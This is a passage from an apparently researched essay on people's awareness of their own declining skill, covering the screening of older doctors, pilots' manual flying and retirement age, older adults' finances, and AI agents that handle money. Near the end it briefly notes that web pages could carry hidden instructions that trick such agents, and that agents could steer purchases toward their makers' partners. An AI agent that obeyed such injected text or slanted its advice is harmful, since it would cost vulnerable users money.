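Critics of screening doubt that the tests measure the right thing. Most cognitive tests compare a person with the general population of the same age, and there are few norms for doctors. A surgeon who outscored 95% of people her age at 45 and is average for her age at 72 would pass, despite a large decline. The average itself falls with age. According to a review cited by the Association of American Medical Colleges, cognitive ability declines by more than 20% on average between 40 and 75, with wide variation between people. An average score also doesn't show whether she can still operate safely. A norm drawn from doctors who perform well would be more useful.

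The evidence linking test scores to patients' outcomes is also weak. KevinMD's *Cognitive decline and surgery* (2024), a post on a doctors' blog, quotes the complaint that nobody has shown that scores on MicroCog, a computerised cognitive test, match performance in surgery. *When should surgeons retire?*, a review of 36 articles, found that the effect of a surgeon's age on deaths and complications varied considerably between studies, and that there are few real markers of surgical performance to test against. Experience may make up for some decline. The American College of Surgeons (2024) cites a British study of 950 lung transplant patients, who survived longer if their surgeon was over 48. But a surgeon of 50 is in mid-career, so this is weak evidence about surgeons of 75.

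Supporters reply that average performance falls with age across many specialties, and that waiting for proof means acting only after patients are injured. I find the first point stronger, though an average is weak grounds for restricting one person.

Another objection is that impairment can begin well before 70. Testing everyone would catch early cases and remove the complaint about age, but it would produce many more false alarms for each real case. Among 1,000 doctors over 70, of whom 13% are impaired, a hypothetical test that catches 90% of impaired doctors and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones would flag about 161, of whom 117 (73%) are impaired. Among 1,000 doctors in their forties, of whom perhaps 0.5% are impaired, the same test would flag about 54, of whom only four or five are impaired. The others would face further tests and some worry about their careers needlessly. Faster and more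 accurate tests would strengthen the case for testing everyone.

### The lawsuit

In February 2020 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against discrimination at work, sued Yale New Haven Hospital. According to Relias Media's *EEOC Sues Hospital for Mandatory Exams for Employees at Age 70 Years*, the agency argued that the policy singles people out by age, without any sign that they have declined. The suit relies on the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which allows an age rule only where age is a genuine qualification that the job reasonably requires. It also relies on the Americans with Disabilities Act, which allows medical examinations of employees only if they relate to the job and the business needs them.

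In March 2022 the EEOC told the judge that the hospital had admitted it could not show that its policy made patients safer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Yale Lacks Proof Testing Older Doctors Aided Safety, EEOC Says* (2022). The agency said this defeated the hospital's defence, but the following month the court refused to let the EEOC seek an early ruling on that basis.

The admission is less damaging than it sounds, because a hospital that removes an impaired doctor from practice never sees the errors that doctor would have made. With only 18 such doctors, even a careful comparison of patients' outcomes would probably find no difference. Hospitals that run these programmes would have to pool their data to settle the question, and the lawsuit has made them less willing to run programmes at all. KFF Health News reports that Hartford HealthCare and Driscoll Children's Hospital in Texas paused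 or closed theirs, while Yale continued its own. Gallagher guesses that as many as 200 programmes exist in the US, which has more than 6,000 hospitals.

Both sides had asked the judge to decide the case without a trial, but on 23 October 2026 the judge cleared it to go to one, as Colvin (2026) reports in *Yale New Haven Hospital can't ditch lawsuit over age-biased physician test*. Employment Practices Solutions' *EEOC Lawsuit Against Yale for Age Discrimination Will Proceed* (2026) summarises the reasoning. Both sides accept that age is the best single predictor of cognitive decline and that decline can be hard to detect. They disagree about whether the tests are vital to patient safety and whether the policy is too broad. Yale says that assessing older staff one by one would be impossible or highly impractical. The court held that a trial must settle whether 70 is a legitimate stand-in for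 fitness to practise, because that is a question of fact.

Hospitals that avoid age rules and handle doctors case by case can also be sued. In February 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a 71-year-old emergency doctor's age discrimination claim against University of Pittsburgh Physicians (Kelley Drye, *When Performance Management Meets Age Bias Claims*). American law allows age limits in some other jobs, including retirement at 65 for airline pilots.

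The argument among doctors has moved from whether to test older colleagues to how to test them fairly. In January 2026 Gallagher and his co-authors published a commentary in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that defended compulsory screening from about 70 but criticised how hospitals do it. They had interviewed 21 medical leaders and read the policies of 29 organisations. Fewer than a quarter of the policies set out a standard for restricting a doctor's work, or mentioned an appeals process. The commentary recommends independent testing, confidential results and a right of appeal. It also recommends that hospitals look for lighter changes, such as fewer night shifts or lower-risk patients, before withdrawing a doctor's privileges, and that they count the doctors who retire instead of taking the test. These safeguards would make screening easier to accept, but they would not show that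 it protects patients.

### When the machine improves

Screening is meant to find doctors whose skills have declined. It can't detect when AI has overtaken doctors whose skills haven't changed, as it already has on some diagnostic tasks.

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports a study published in *Science* that compared Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes an earlier version of the test, in which the doctor or the AI starts with a short summary of a real published case and asks for more information, such as a symptom, an examination finding, or a blood test. A separate AI model holds the case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. MAI-DxO simulates a panel of physicians who propose diagnoses and choose which tests to order.

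In the October study, the system got 83% of very hard cases right, while physicians who could use reference materials got 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. In the earlier version, Medical Economics reports, the system scored 85.5% and a group of 21 American and British physicians averaged 20%. The system's score on hard cases changed little between the two versions, while the physicians' score nearly doubled, so the physicians' score depends a good deal on which doctors take the test and under what conditions.

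Judging by the averages alone, an average generalist with no special reason to trust their own answer should go with the system's when the two disagree. On the very hard cases, the system is right 83% of the time and the average physician 36%. The physician can therefore be right where the system is wrong in at most 17% of cases. If that happens in all 17%, the system must be right where the physician is wrong in 64% (83 − 36 + 17). So when exactly one of them is right, it is the system at least 79% of the time. The same calculation gives at least 73% for the emergency cases.

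Few doctors know whether they are average, however, and the study doesn't help them find out. It also tested generalists on cases that would often end up with a specialist, and a kidney doctor may do far better than 36% on a kidney problem. A medical journal chose the cases because they were hard, while most patients with a cough have something more ordinary. On ordinary cases, the gap between doctors and the AI could be small, or doctors could do better.

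The simulation also gives accurate findings to anyone who asks the right question. Real patients forget things or leave out how much they drink, and someone has to examine them physically. If a doctor's examination skills have slipped, the AI will work from poor information even when the doctor defers to it on the diagnosis, and the doctor may never know.

Results from real patients agree with those from the simulation. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports a study, also in *Science*, that included actual cases from a Boston emergency department. Researchers graded diagnoses by OpenAI's o1 at three points, from first assessment to admission, and the model matched and often outperformed doctors. The model dates from 2024, so current systems probably do better. But the cases came from past patients, so the model's answers didn't affect anyone's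 treatment. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) recommends using such models for second opinions until prospective trials have been done.

Asking AI for a second opinion is an easy way to start, because the doctor keeps the decision and can compare answers. Its value depends on how the doctor handles disagreements and whether they stay skilled enough to judge them. That isn't guaranteed, since endoscopists appear to have lost some skill after working with AI. A doctor who wants to know when to defer could write down a diagnosis before looking at the AI's, then check both against what the patient turned out to have. After a few hundred cases, they would learn more about how they compare with the AI than they could from any published average.

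## Do pilots know when their flying skills have faded?

Airline pilots lose skill mostly through disuse, which is now also a worry for people who use AI at work. Autopilots do most of the flying, while the pilots watch and take over if something fails. Pilots usually notice that they have become rusty, but they are worse at judging whether they are still good enough and which skills they have lost.

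*The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) describes an Airbus A321 returning to East Midlands Airport in England in mild weather. The crew decided to fly the approach by hand, presumably because they thought they could do it. They had forgotten to select a setting on the flight computer, so the flight director, a display that shows pilots which way to steer, did not prompt them to descend. When they noticed they were slightly high, they switched the flight director off and relied on the basic instruments. The pilot couldn't hold the aircraft steady, the speed dropped too low and the tail hit the runway. Investigators found that the aircraft was working properly and that the pilot's manual flying was inadequate.

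### Rusty, but sure they could do it

In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) tested 30 US airline pilots during their regular retraining. Each flew five manoeuvres in a simulator: a takeoff, an engine failure during takeoff, a holding pattern (flying loops while waiting to land), an instrument approach and a missed approach (giving up on a landing and climbing away). They had no automatic throttle, flight director or map, and no briefing on the manoeuvres beforehand. An examiner graded them from 1 to 5. A 4 met the standard for the US airline transport pilot certificate, and a 3 meant minor deviations that the pilot promptly corrected. The average grade was below 4 on every manoeuvre, ranging from 3.2 for takeoffs to less than 2.4 for holding.

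Gillen also asked the pilots whether they agreed that they could handle a takeoff, engine failure, approach and missed approach on basic instruments alone. About half strongly agreed and the rest somewhat agreed. Their survey answers did not correlate with their grades, and Gillen concluded that they had a false sense of confidence.

That may be a little harsh, because the pilots said only that they could fly the manoeuvres, not that they would meet the certificate standard, and a pilot who earns a 3 has flown the manoeuvre with small errors. The question also left out holding, which they flew worst. With 30 pilots giving only two different answers, a modest correlation would have been hard to detect. Still, an airline pilot should be able to meet the airline standard, and none of them seems to have suspected a serious problem.

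Of the pilots surveyed, 79% agreed that their own basic instrument skills had declined over time. Similarly, AIN's *Pilots Speak Out on Automation in EASA Survey* reports that 80% of 151 respondents to a European regulator's survey said that pilots' flying skills decline for lack of practice. But 68% of those respondents also said that when the automation reaches its limits and disconnects, recovering the aircraft could be beyond pilots' capabilities. Recovering from a sudden disconnection is harder than flying a planned approach, so the two surveys are not strictly comparable. Even so, pilots seem to accept decline in themselves as readily as in others, while doubting other pilots' ability to cope more than their own. Noticing a decline does not tell pilots whether they can still do a task well enough, which they need to know to decide whether to hand it over.

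Pilots may also overestimate how much they practise. More than three-quarters of Gillen's pilots said they often practised basic instrument skills. In a later study of 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, 11 said they at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp but left on the flight director, a system that calculates which way the pilot should move the controls. Only two ever switched off both.

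### Losing track of the aircraft

That later study, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), tested 16 volunteer pilots who had flown almost 18,000 hours on average. They flew a simulator with different amounts of automation while the researchers counted large errors, such as straying more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

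The pilots mostly retained their hand-flying skills. On arrival, with the autopilot and flight director off, they missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds and 5 of 48 altitudes. On autopilot, they missed 4 speeds and 1 altitude, and the differences were not statistically significant. They struggled more in the missed approach, where they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds without the flight director and 2 of 32 with it.

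The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate using radio beacons, without the flight computer and its map. All 16 had learned to do this in training, but none still practised it. Only one completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Four read out an altitude from their chart and then failed to descend to it, and three went below the minimum altitude for the approach. The pilots could still operate the beacon equipment, so their errors came from losing track of where they were and what came next.

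The researchers also gave the pilots faulty instruments and disabled the warning system that would normally identify the fault. With one exception, the pilots said aloud each time that something was wrong. But when the altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 strayed from their altitude, and when the airspeed readings failed, 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. The pilots could tell that the instruments were failing but often couldn't work out how to respond, and a supervised handover leaves that job to them.

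Casner's team asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the flight computer was navigating and 5% when they navigated themselves. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner suggests that pilots keep their thinking skills only if they follow what the computer is doing. But the researchers measured mind-wandering and errors in the same session, so the correlation could also arise because easily distracted people navigate badly, whatever their habits over the years.

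### Recent practice matters more than experience

In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand. They grouped the pilots into short-haul and long-haul captains and first officers to separate the effects of seniority and practice. Whether pilots flew short-haul or long-haul was the strongest predictor of performance, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice predicted performance much better than total flying hours or time since flight school.

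*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains, who averaged about 15,000 flying hours, with 30 short-haul first officers, who averaged about 3,400. In the previous 30 days, the captains had averaged 3.4 landings and the first officers 16.6. Seven captains and two first officers drifted further from the approach path than their licences allow.

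The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew an aircraft more than four times as heavy, which may explain some of the difference. But in Ebbatson's tests, recent hand-flying also mattered more than long-term experience, especially for holding the right speed. The hours in a pilot's logbook are therefore a poor measure of their current skill.

### Do the studies disagree?

Gillen's pilots flew every manoeuvre below standard, while Casner's kept most of their hand-flying skill. The table shows why these results are compatible.

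| Study | Pilots | What counted as poor flying | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillen | 30 in regular retraining | A grade below 4 out of 5 | The airline certificate standard |
| Casner and colleagues | 16 paid volunteers | Large errors in speed, altitude or course | The same pilots using more automation |
| Haslbeck and Hoermann | 126 chosen at random | Larger average deviations from the approach path | Pilots with more or less recent practice |

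Casner's team recorded a course error only when the instrument needle reached the end of its scale. In Gillen's study, a pilot who let the needle stay there for more than ten seconds would get a 2. A pilot who earned a 3 from Gillen's examiner could therefore have no errors by Casner's count. Both studies found that pilots' hand-flying was rusty but rarely dangerous. Gillen's pilots did worst at holding, which requires keeping track of position and planning the next turn, the kinds of skill Casner's pilots had lost.

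Casner's pilots also volunteered. Haslbeck's team expected volunteers to be more skilled than average, so they had the airline assign pilots to the earlier study. Gillen found no difference between pilots of large and small airliners, but he had only 12 pilots in one group and 18 in the other, so he could easily have missed one. Haslbeck and Hoermann found a clear difference between long-haul and short-haul crews.

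None of the three studies tested the same pilots before and after their skills faded. Gillen and Casner each show that pilots fall short, and infer a decline because those pilots once passed. Haslbeck and Hoermann make a stronger case that disuse causes the decline, but they did not ask the pilots to rate themselves.

### Pilots who have been away

In *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024) had 24 airline pilots fly a simulated flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles. Eight were current, eight had not flown for 6 to 12 months, and eight had not flown for 12 to 24 months.

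The pilots who had been away longest said they felt less confident and wanted to switch on the autopilot early. But knowledge of how the flight computer and autopilot work was among the things that had faded most, and these pilots were more likely than the others to engage the automation in the wrong mode. Delegating a task to a machine also takes skill, which can fade along with the skill of doing the task.

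The pilots who had been away for 6 to 12 months said they felt confident and wanted to fly by hand, and they did so for longest. Six of the eight also made mistakes entering a holding pattern into the flight computer, compared with three of eight in each of the other groups. With groups this small the difference could be chance, and hand-flying is a different skill from programming a computer. Still, people may be most overconfident after a moderate break, when flying still feels familiar. One pilot from the group that had been away longest said they "had the comfort and confidence but not the performance".

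Three of the 12 pilots who entered the holding pattern wrongly noticed the error only when the researchers asked how they had checked the pattern. They had looked at the map and thought it seemed right. While answering, they realised they had never compared it with the published chart.

Lubold's team recommends teaching pilots to assess themselves with video replays, questionnaires and debriefings. The study did not test such training, but the fact that three pilots found their own mistakes suggests that asking people specific questions about what they did may work better than asking how well they think they did. The team also warns that pilots who have learned to assess themselves may not do so unless prompted.

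### Why airlines test everyone

Private pilots in the United States have long had to rely heavily on their own judgement about when they need more training. In *Private Pilot Flight Skill Retention 8, 16, and 24 Months Following Certification*, Childs, Spears and Prophet (1983) followed FAA employees who had recently qualified. Their error rate rose from about 9% when they qualified to 42% two years later. Most of them had flown little in the second year.

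After eight months, the pilots' predictions of their overall performance correlated at 0.50 with how they flew, and their ratings after the flight correlated at 0.69. For individual tasks, the average correlation was only 0.36. Some of that drop is expected because single-task scores rest on fewer measurements and are noisier, but it also suggests that pilots can often tell that they need a refresher without knowing which skills to practice. The law required a flight review every two years. Childs and colleagues thought this was too infrequent and found that the review lacked objective standards.

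Airline pilots must take regular simulator checks, whatever they think of their own skill. The checks make them practise, and an examiner sees errors that they may miss. But the checks cover only some of what can go wrong. In Casner's study, seven of the 16 pilots said their airline's training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings, and these seven handled the instrument failures they were tested on no better than the rest. Casner's team suspects that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which doesn't prepare pilots for others.

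Checks can also miss how pilots perform when they are tired and surprised. Haslbeck's 57 pilots had four simulator sessions a year, yet nine exceeded the licence limits when the researchers disabled the autopilot without warning, in a session timed to resemble the end of a long overnight flight. The captains' two most recent sessions had concentrated on decision-making and the first officers' on manual flying, which may have widened the gap between the two groups. How useful a check is depends greatly on what it includes.

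Medical examinations are meant to catch illness, but examiners depend partly on what pilots report. Darragh (2026), in *Pilots Hide Things From Their AME and Congress Just Admitted Why*, says that pilots withhold information from their medical examiners because they fear losing their careers. In late September 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed two bills to modernise how the FAA handles mental health and medication. A pilot who hides a condition may already know they are impaired, so training in self-assessment would not help, but a lower penalty for reporting the condition might.

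### Should pilots be able to fly after 65?

An age limit removes the need to judge individual pilots. It protects passengers from decline that checks and medical examinations miss, but it grounds people who still fly well. It does not address skills lost through disuse, which can affect a long-haul pilot at 40.

The United States and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets rules for international flights, require airline pilots to retire at 65. In 2025 the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade group, proposed raising the limit to 67. According to ABC 17 News, IATA argued that problems had not increased after the limit rose from 60 to 65 in 2006, and that Canada, Australia and New Zealand have no maximum age. Plane & Pilot's *ICAO to Consider Raising Pilot Retirement Age* reports that the proposal included a standard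 system for overseeing age-related risks.

Flying's *What Different Nations Are Saying About Raising Pilot Retirement Age* reports that India, China and Iran were among the countries that objected to a proposal to raise the retirement age. Opponents cited pilots' health, cognitive decline and a lack of conclusive data. ICAO rejected the proposal, and the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a union, welcomed the decision. In ALPA's *ICAO Rejects Airline Industry Proposal to Raise Pilot Retirement Age* (2025), the union's president said that current medical science and data did not support an increase.

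Both sides of the debate over the pilot retirement age overstate the evidence. Airline accidents are so rare that a moderate increase in risk among a few older pilots might not show up after 2006. Senator Ted Cruz, who supports raising the limit, argues in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Urges President Trump to Advocate for Raising the Pilot Retirement Age* that performance depends more on experience than on age. But Haslbeck and Hoermann found that recent practice matters more than total experience for hand-flying. Their results don't support the current limit either, because the long-haul captains in the earlier study were 50 on average, so we can learn little from them about pilots of 66.

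Airlines also have a commercial reason to want a higher retirement age. IATA's *US Pilot Demographics Could Challenge Long-Term Growth* (2026) warns that retirements and high training costs are limiting the supply of American pilots. Congress refused to raise the age in 2024, and if the US raised it alone, older American pilots could be kept off international routes. Shepardson's *White House withdraws former Delta pilot for international aviation post* (2026) reports that the White House withdrew its nominee for ambassador to ICAO in September 2026 without giving a reason. The union had opposed the nominee, who supported a higher age limit.

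The ICAO assembly next meets in 2028. IATA says that countries disagreed about the age limit in 2025 but broadly supported collecting more data on whether to raise it. Such data is scarce because the limit forces most airline pilots to stop before they turn 66. Countries without a maximum age could supply some, especially if they recorded simulator results as well as accidents.

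## Do people hand over their finances in time?

People who manage their own money face no road test, simulator check or retirement age, so they have to decide for themselves when to stop. They can also pass the job to a spouse, a child or an adviser, which has let researchers study delegation as well as stopping. In the United States, few people hand over their finances after their memory declines. Those who don't notice the decline do so even less often and lose more money.

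### What unnoticed decline costs

Mazzonna and Peracchi (2024), in *Are Older People Aware of Their Cognitive Decline?*, followed 16,270 people aged 50 to 80 who answered the money questions for their household in the Health and Retirement Study between 1998 and 2014. The survey interviews a representative panel of Americans aged 50 and over every two years.

At each interview, people first said whether their memory was better, worse or about the same as last time. The interviewer then read out ten words, and people recalled as many as they could, immediately and again a few minutes later, for a score out of 20. Mazzonna and Peracchi called a memory loss severe if the score fell by at least 20% between interviews. They called anyone unaware who had a severe loss but said their memory was the same or better.

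Over about seven years, roughly 60% of people had at least one severe memory loss, with the first at an average age of 64. Most of these losses were much milder than dementia, and in 77% of cases the person was unaware of the loss. People's reports about their memory had little to do with their scores, as 23% of those with a severe loss said their memory had got worse, compared with 20% of those without one.

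The 77% probably overstates how many people missed a real decline, because the scores are noisy. The average score fell by only about a quarter of a word between interviews, yet a quarter of people dropped by 20% or more. Someone who had a good day at one interview and an ordinary day at the next would count as having a severe loss, even though they would be right to say nothing had changed.

Even so, over the two years in which the memory loss occurred, unaware people ended up about $31,000 worse off than similar people without a severe loss, while aware people ended up about $5,000 worse off. The $5,000 figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gap between the two groups is 6.8% of average wealth.

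| Wealth at the previous interview | Average wealth | Unaware, compared with no severe loss | Aware, compared with no severe loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest quarter | about 0 | −$2,700 | −$3,400 |
| Second quarter | $104,500 | −$4,300 | −$2,600 |
| Third quarter | $306,400 | −$12,900 | −$9,500 |
| Richest quarter | $1,074,600 | −$52,000 | +$40,900 |

Awareness made a clear difference only among the richest quarter, where the gap was $93,000. The loss among the unaware is well established, but the gap also includes a gain among the aware that could easily be due to chance.

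The losses were mostly in financial assets, and they were largest among people who were unaware of their memory decline and had recently traded shares or funds. Households had no significant losses when the person with memory decline did not handle the money. Both patterns suggest that bad decisions caused the losses. The unaware group had also started with slightly better memory and health, which may be why they stayed confident.

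### Were they spending the money on purpose?

A person who expects to die sooner, has medical bills or wants to help their children may sensibly run down their savings, so Mazzonna and Peracchi checked for each of these reasons. After a severe memory loss, people who were aware of it became slightly more pessimistic about how long they would live, but unaware people did not, so only the aware had this reason to spend faster. The unaware did not spend more on medical care or on anything else the survey covered, and they gave no more to their children. Their financial wealth also fell short of what average market returns on their holdings would have produced.

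Financial losses could also cause memory loss, through stress. To test this, the researchers predicted each household's gains and losses from the assets it held and market movements outside its control. These predictions were essentially unrelated to who suffered memory loss or who was aware of it.

This makes planned spending an unlikely explanation, but the researchers could not see the decisions themselves, so they cannot separate bad investments from fraud. People unaware of their decline also lost money from savings accounts and assets such as jewellery, which suggests that scams played some part. The result also depends on how decline is measured. When Mazzonna and Peracchi replaced the 20% cutoff with the size of the change in score, awareness made no significant difference on average and mattered only among the people whose scores had fallen most.

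### Few people hand over at all

Mazzonna and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to see whether people pass control of their finances to their spouse. The survey asks one member of each couple about the household's money, and the researchers counted a handover whenever the other spouse took over answering those questions. On average, 0.8% handed over from one interview to the next.

After a first severe memory loss, people who noticed their decline became 0.9 to 1.2 percentage points more likely to hand over their finances to their spouse. The increase was 0.6 to 0.7 points smaller for those who didn't notice, so noticing at least doubled the effect. Only about 3% of the sample ever handed over their finances, although 52% had at least one severe memory loss.

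The gap between aware and unaware people was about the same when the researchers counted only those whose scores never recovered, so noisy tests are unlikely to explain it. The measure of handovers misses those to children and advisers, and a spouse may answer the survey's questions for reasons unrelated to skill. In the 2020 version of their earlier paper, Mazzonna and Peracchi found no sign that couples switched soon after a decline, but an effect this small would be easy to miss.

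Many people who recall fewer words can still run a household budget, so the low rate does not prove that people hand over their finances too late. People can also protect themselves by taking less financial risk. After a decline, those who were aware of it cut the share of their financial wealth in risky assets by about 3 percentage points, from an average of 24%, and those who were unaware cut it by about half as much. The 2024 paper found no such difference between the groups, so this result is less certain than the one on wealth.

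### When people want to hand over

In *Cognitive Decline, Limited Awareness, Imperfect Agency, and Financial Well-Being*, Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues (2023) asked roughly 2,500 American clients of the investment company Vanguard what they expected to happen to them. The respondents' average age was 74, and their median financial wealth was $1.2 million.

The clients had a realistic idea of their risk of cognitive decline. Walsh (2023), in *When Is It Too Late to Give Up Control of Your Finances?*, reports that on average they put their chance of at least five years of decline at 29%, while the actual figure was 34%. Most already had a relative or friend they trusted to take over and do a good job. This surprised the researchers and may not hold for poorer or lonelier people.

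Nearly 84% wanted to keep control after decline began and give it up only shortly before they lost the ability to manage their money altogether. Most also worried that they would hold on too long because they might not recognise their own decline, and knowing the odds of decline does not help a person notice when it begins.

Few people could name a price for good timing directly, so the researchers inferred it from their answers to other questions. A quarter would pay more than $50,000 to make sure the transfer happened at the right time, and about 15% would pay more than $100,000. These are large sums even for this group, but nobody in the survey had to pay them. For comparison, the unaware people in Mazzonna and Peracchi's richest quarter lost about $50,000 in two years.

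Waiting until the last moment to hand over finances is risky because mistakes start early. *Financial Mistakes and Exploitation in Dementia* (Smith, 2026) summarises research by the health economist Lauren Hersch Nicholas, who found that missed payments and falling credit scores can appear up to six years before a dementia diagnosis. The damage is worst in lower-income communities, which the Vanguard survey did not cover.

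### Evidence that people judge their money skills well

Some research finds better self-knowledge. *Relationship between Perceived and Objective Financial Abilities among Older Adults* (McDonough, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analysed ten years of data on 2,802 older Americans, who rated how well they managed money and did practical tasks, such as working out what a gym membership would cost or filling in part of a tax return. People did better on the tasks in years when they reported fewer difficulties with money, and this link grew stronger over the decade.

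In an article about the study, McDonough writes that people with mild cognitive impairment also judged their skills appropriately. Among the 87 participants diagnosed with dementia during the study, people's judgments of their skills were not linked to their actual skills. Binghamton University's *Study finds seniors are money savvy* (2026) reports that some people with Alzheimer's disease do badly but think they are good with money, while others make the opposite mistake. McDonough concludes that people can still see their decline and protect themselves for a period after it begins.

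This evidence is weaker than it sounds. People whose self-ratings rise and fall with their performance are noticing something, but they could still rate themselves too highly every year. The tasks were also everyday ones, such as pricing a gym membership, and people who do them well may still choose bad investments. Mazzonna and Peracchi found the largest losses among people who traded shares. *Financial Decision‐Making, Financial Literacy, and Cognitive Function*, an Australian study by Htun, Sinclair and colleagues, found a mismatch between how people approaching old age rated their financial literacy and what they knew.

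Findings on mild impairment also conflict. *Self-Awareness of Cognitive Efficiency, Cognitive Status, Insight, and Financial Capacity* cites research in which people with mild impairment overestimated themselves on every kind of cognitive task, and a meta-analysis that found they were aware of their deficits. Another finding it cites may explain some of the disagreement. Awareness is high among people who score at least 24 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test of cognition, declines steadily as scores drop from 23 to 13, and is low at 12 and below.

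In the two main studies, Mazzonna and Peracchi asked participants whether their memory had changed, while McDonough asked how well they handled money at the time. McDonough's question is more useful for deciding whether to hand over finances, because people who struggle with money get reminders of it, such as a late fee or a form they can't finish, but don't get similar reminders about how many words they can recall. If McDonough is right, many people in early decline could make a sensible decision about their household finances. They may still not act on that decision, since even people who knew their memory was failing rarely handed over their finances.

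### What AI agents can do with money

In September 2026, OpenAI and Meta both launched personal agents, AI assistants that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. At first, people needed a ChatGPT Pro subscription, which starts at $100 a month, to get one of OpenAI's agents, called Dots, on a personal account (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

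OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot that catches an unexpected rise in the user's internet bill and looks for a better deal. A Dot may also notice a price drop on a television the user bought and, with the user's approval, request a refund. In the US, a Dot can buy things with the user's approval through a feature called Wallet. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) adds that Dots can sign in to websites with a password manager.

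Meta's agent, Muse, can send emails, book travel, fill out forms and make purchases for users in the US (Chowdhury, 2026, *Meta launches Muse AI in US*). On 1 October, *Meta's Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Muse would soon place orders by itself at online stores that use Shopify. Shortly before the launch, *Meta wants you to trust its Muse AI with your calendar* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that Muse would also track spending on users' bank accounts.

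Having an agent watch bills suits someone in early decline, because it can spot problems they would have missed. Letting an agent buy things with the person's approval relies on judgement that may be fading, since someone who would fall for a bogus offer may also approve it when the agent asks. Neither addresses the largest losses in Mazzonna and Peracchi's data, which came from investing.

### How an AI differs from a spouse or adviser

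An AI agent can cost much less than a human adviser. An adviser with a 1% annual fee would charge $12,000 a year on $1.2 million, while a year of ChatGPT Plus costs $240, although the two don't yet do the same work. Cheaper delegation also reduces the harm from misjudging one's own decline. In the invented example that illustrated the delegation rule, a person who noticed only half of their decline handed over four years late and lost about 200. If the cost of handing over and the value of control together fell from 100 a year to 50, the same person should hand over in year 2 but would do so in year 4 and lose about 50.

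An AI agent is also available to people who have no one to ask. A spouse is often about the same age and may be declining too, or may die first. People can give an agent one job at a time, starting with the bills, which may appeal to the 84% who did not want to give up control at the onset of decline. But access to the agent depends on a company that can raise its prices, change the product or withdraw it, and an older person may struggle to set up a replacement.

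Any delegate may have interests of their own. Mazzonna and Peracchi warn that a relative or adviser can exploit someone whose judgement is poor, so the delegate needs close monitoring. The maker of an AI agent may likewise earn more when users buy more or choose a partner's shop. PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta’s AI Woes?* (2026) asks whether anyone will pay for Muse. If users don't, the money will probably have to come from sellers or advertisers. Even mentally sharp shoppers find slanted recommendations hard to spot, and a company could give the same slant to millions of people at once.

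Liability is less clear with an AI than with a professional. A US investment adviser has a legal duty to act in the client's interest, and a client can sue an adviser who breaks it. An AI agent cannot be sued, so the user would have to pursue the company behind it, under the company's own terms. If the user approved the purchase, the company can point to that approval, even if the user no longer understood what they were approving. A spouse who makes a bad investment usually shares the loss, so they have a reason to be careful that an AI company lacks.

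An agent could reduce fraud by questioning an unusual payment before it goes through, at any hour and without embarrassing the person. The agent also gives criminals a new target. Anyone who takes over the user's account could reach every site the agent can sign in to, and a web page or message could contain hidden instructions meant to trick the agent. Keverenge reports that Dots will soon have their own email addresses, which scammers could use to contact them.

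Delegating takes skill, as it did for the pilots who engaged the autopilot in the wrong mode. This is partly why Mazzonna and Peracchi doubted in 2020 that encouraging delegation would be enough. The need for skill favours setting up an agent early, but doing so could make later decline harder to see. McDonough suggests that online banking may already make people less aware of their own financial abilities, because it does the calculations for them. An agent that pays every bill on time would also prevent the missed payments that can reveal dementia years before diagnosis.

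## Why is decline hard to notice, and does feedback help?

Signs of decline are often faint, and people may need the failing skill to recognize them. Feedback on a person's own performance seems to help more than general advice. It has changed how older drivers drive for at least a few weeks, and what investors say they would do, but there is little evidence that it leads people to hand over a task.

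### Noticing a mistake takes skill

To notice that she has missed a diagnosis, a doctor needs much of the same knowledge she would have needed to make it. Similarly, a driver who changes lanes without looking over their shoulder doesn't see the car they nearly hit, so they may not realize there was any danger.

Lavallière, Simoneau and colleagues (2012), in *Active training and driving-specific feedback improve older drivers' visual search*, recorded 22 healthy Canadian drivers aged 65 to 85 on a set route. Before any training, one group checked the blind spot in 12.5% of lane changes and the other in 32.3%, although nobody reported difficulty turning their head. Some of the missed checks are habit rather than decline, since studies on real roads have found that younger drivers check only 16% to 31% of the time. In a simulator, though, the same team found that older drivers checked 41% of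 the time and younger ones 86%.

People can still notice a problem after they have lost the ability to deal with it. The airline pilots Casner studied nearly always said aloud that an instrument was faulty, but then often flew badly.

### Small changes and few warnings

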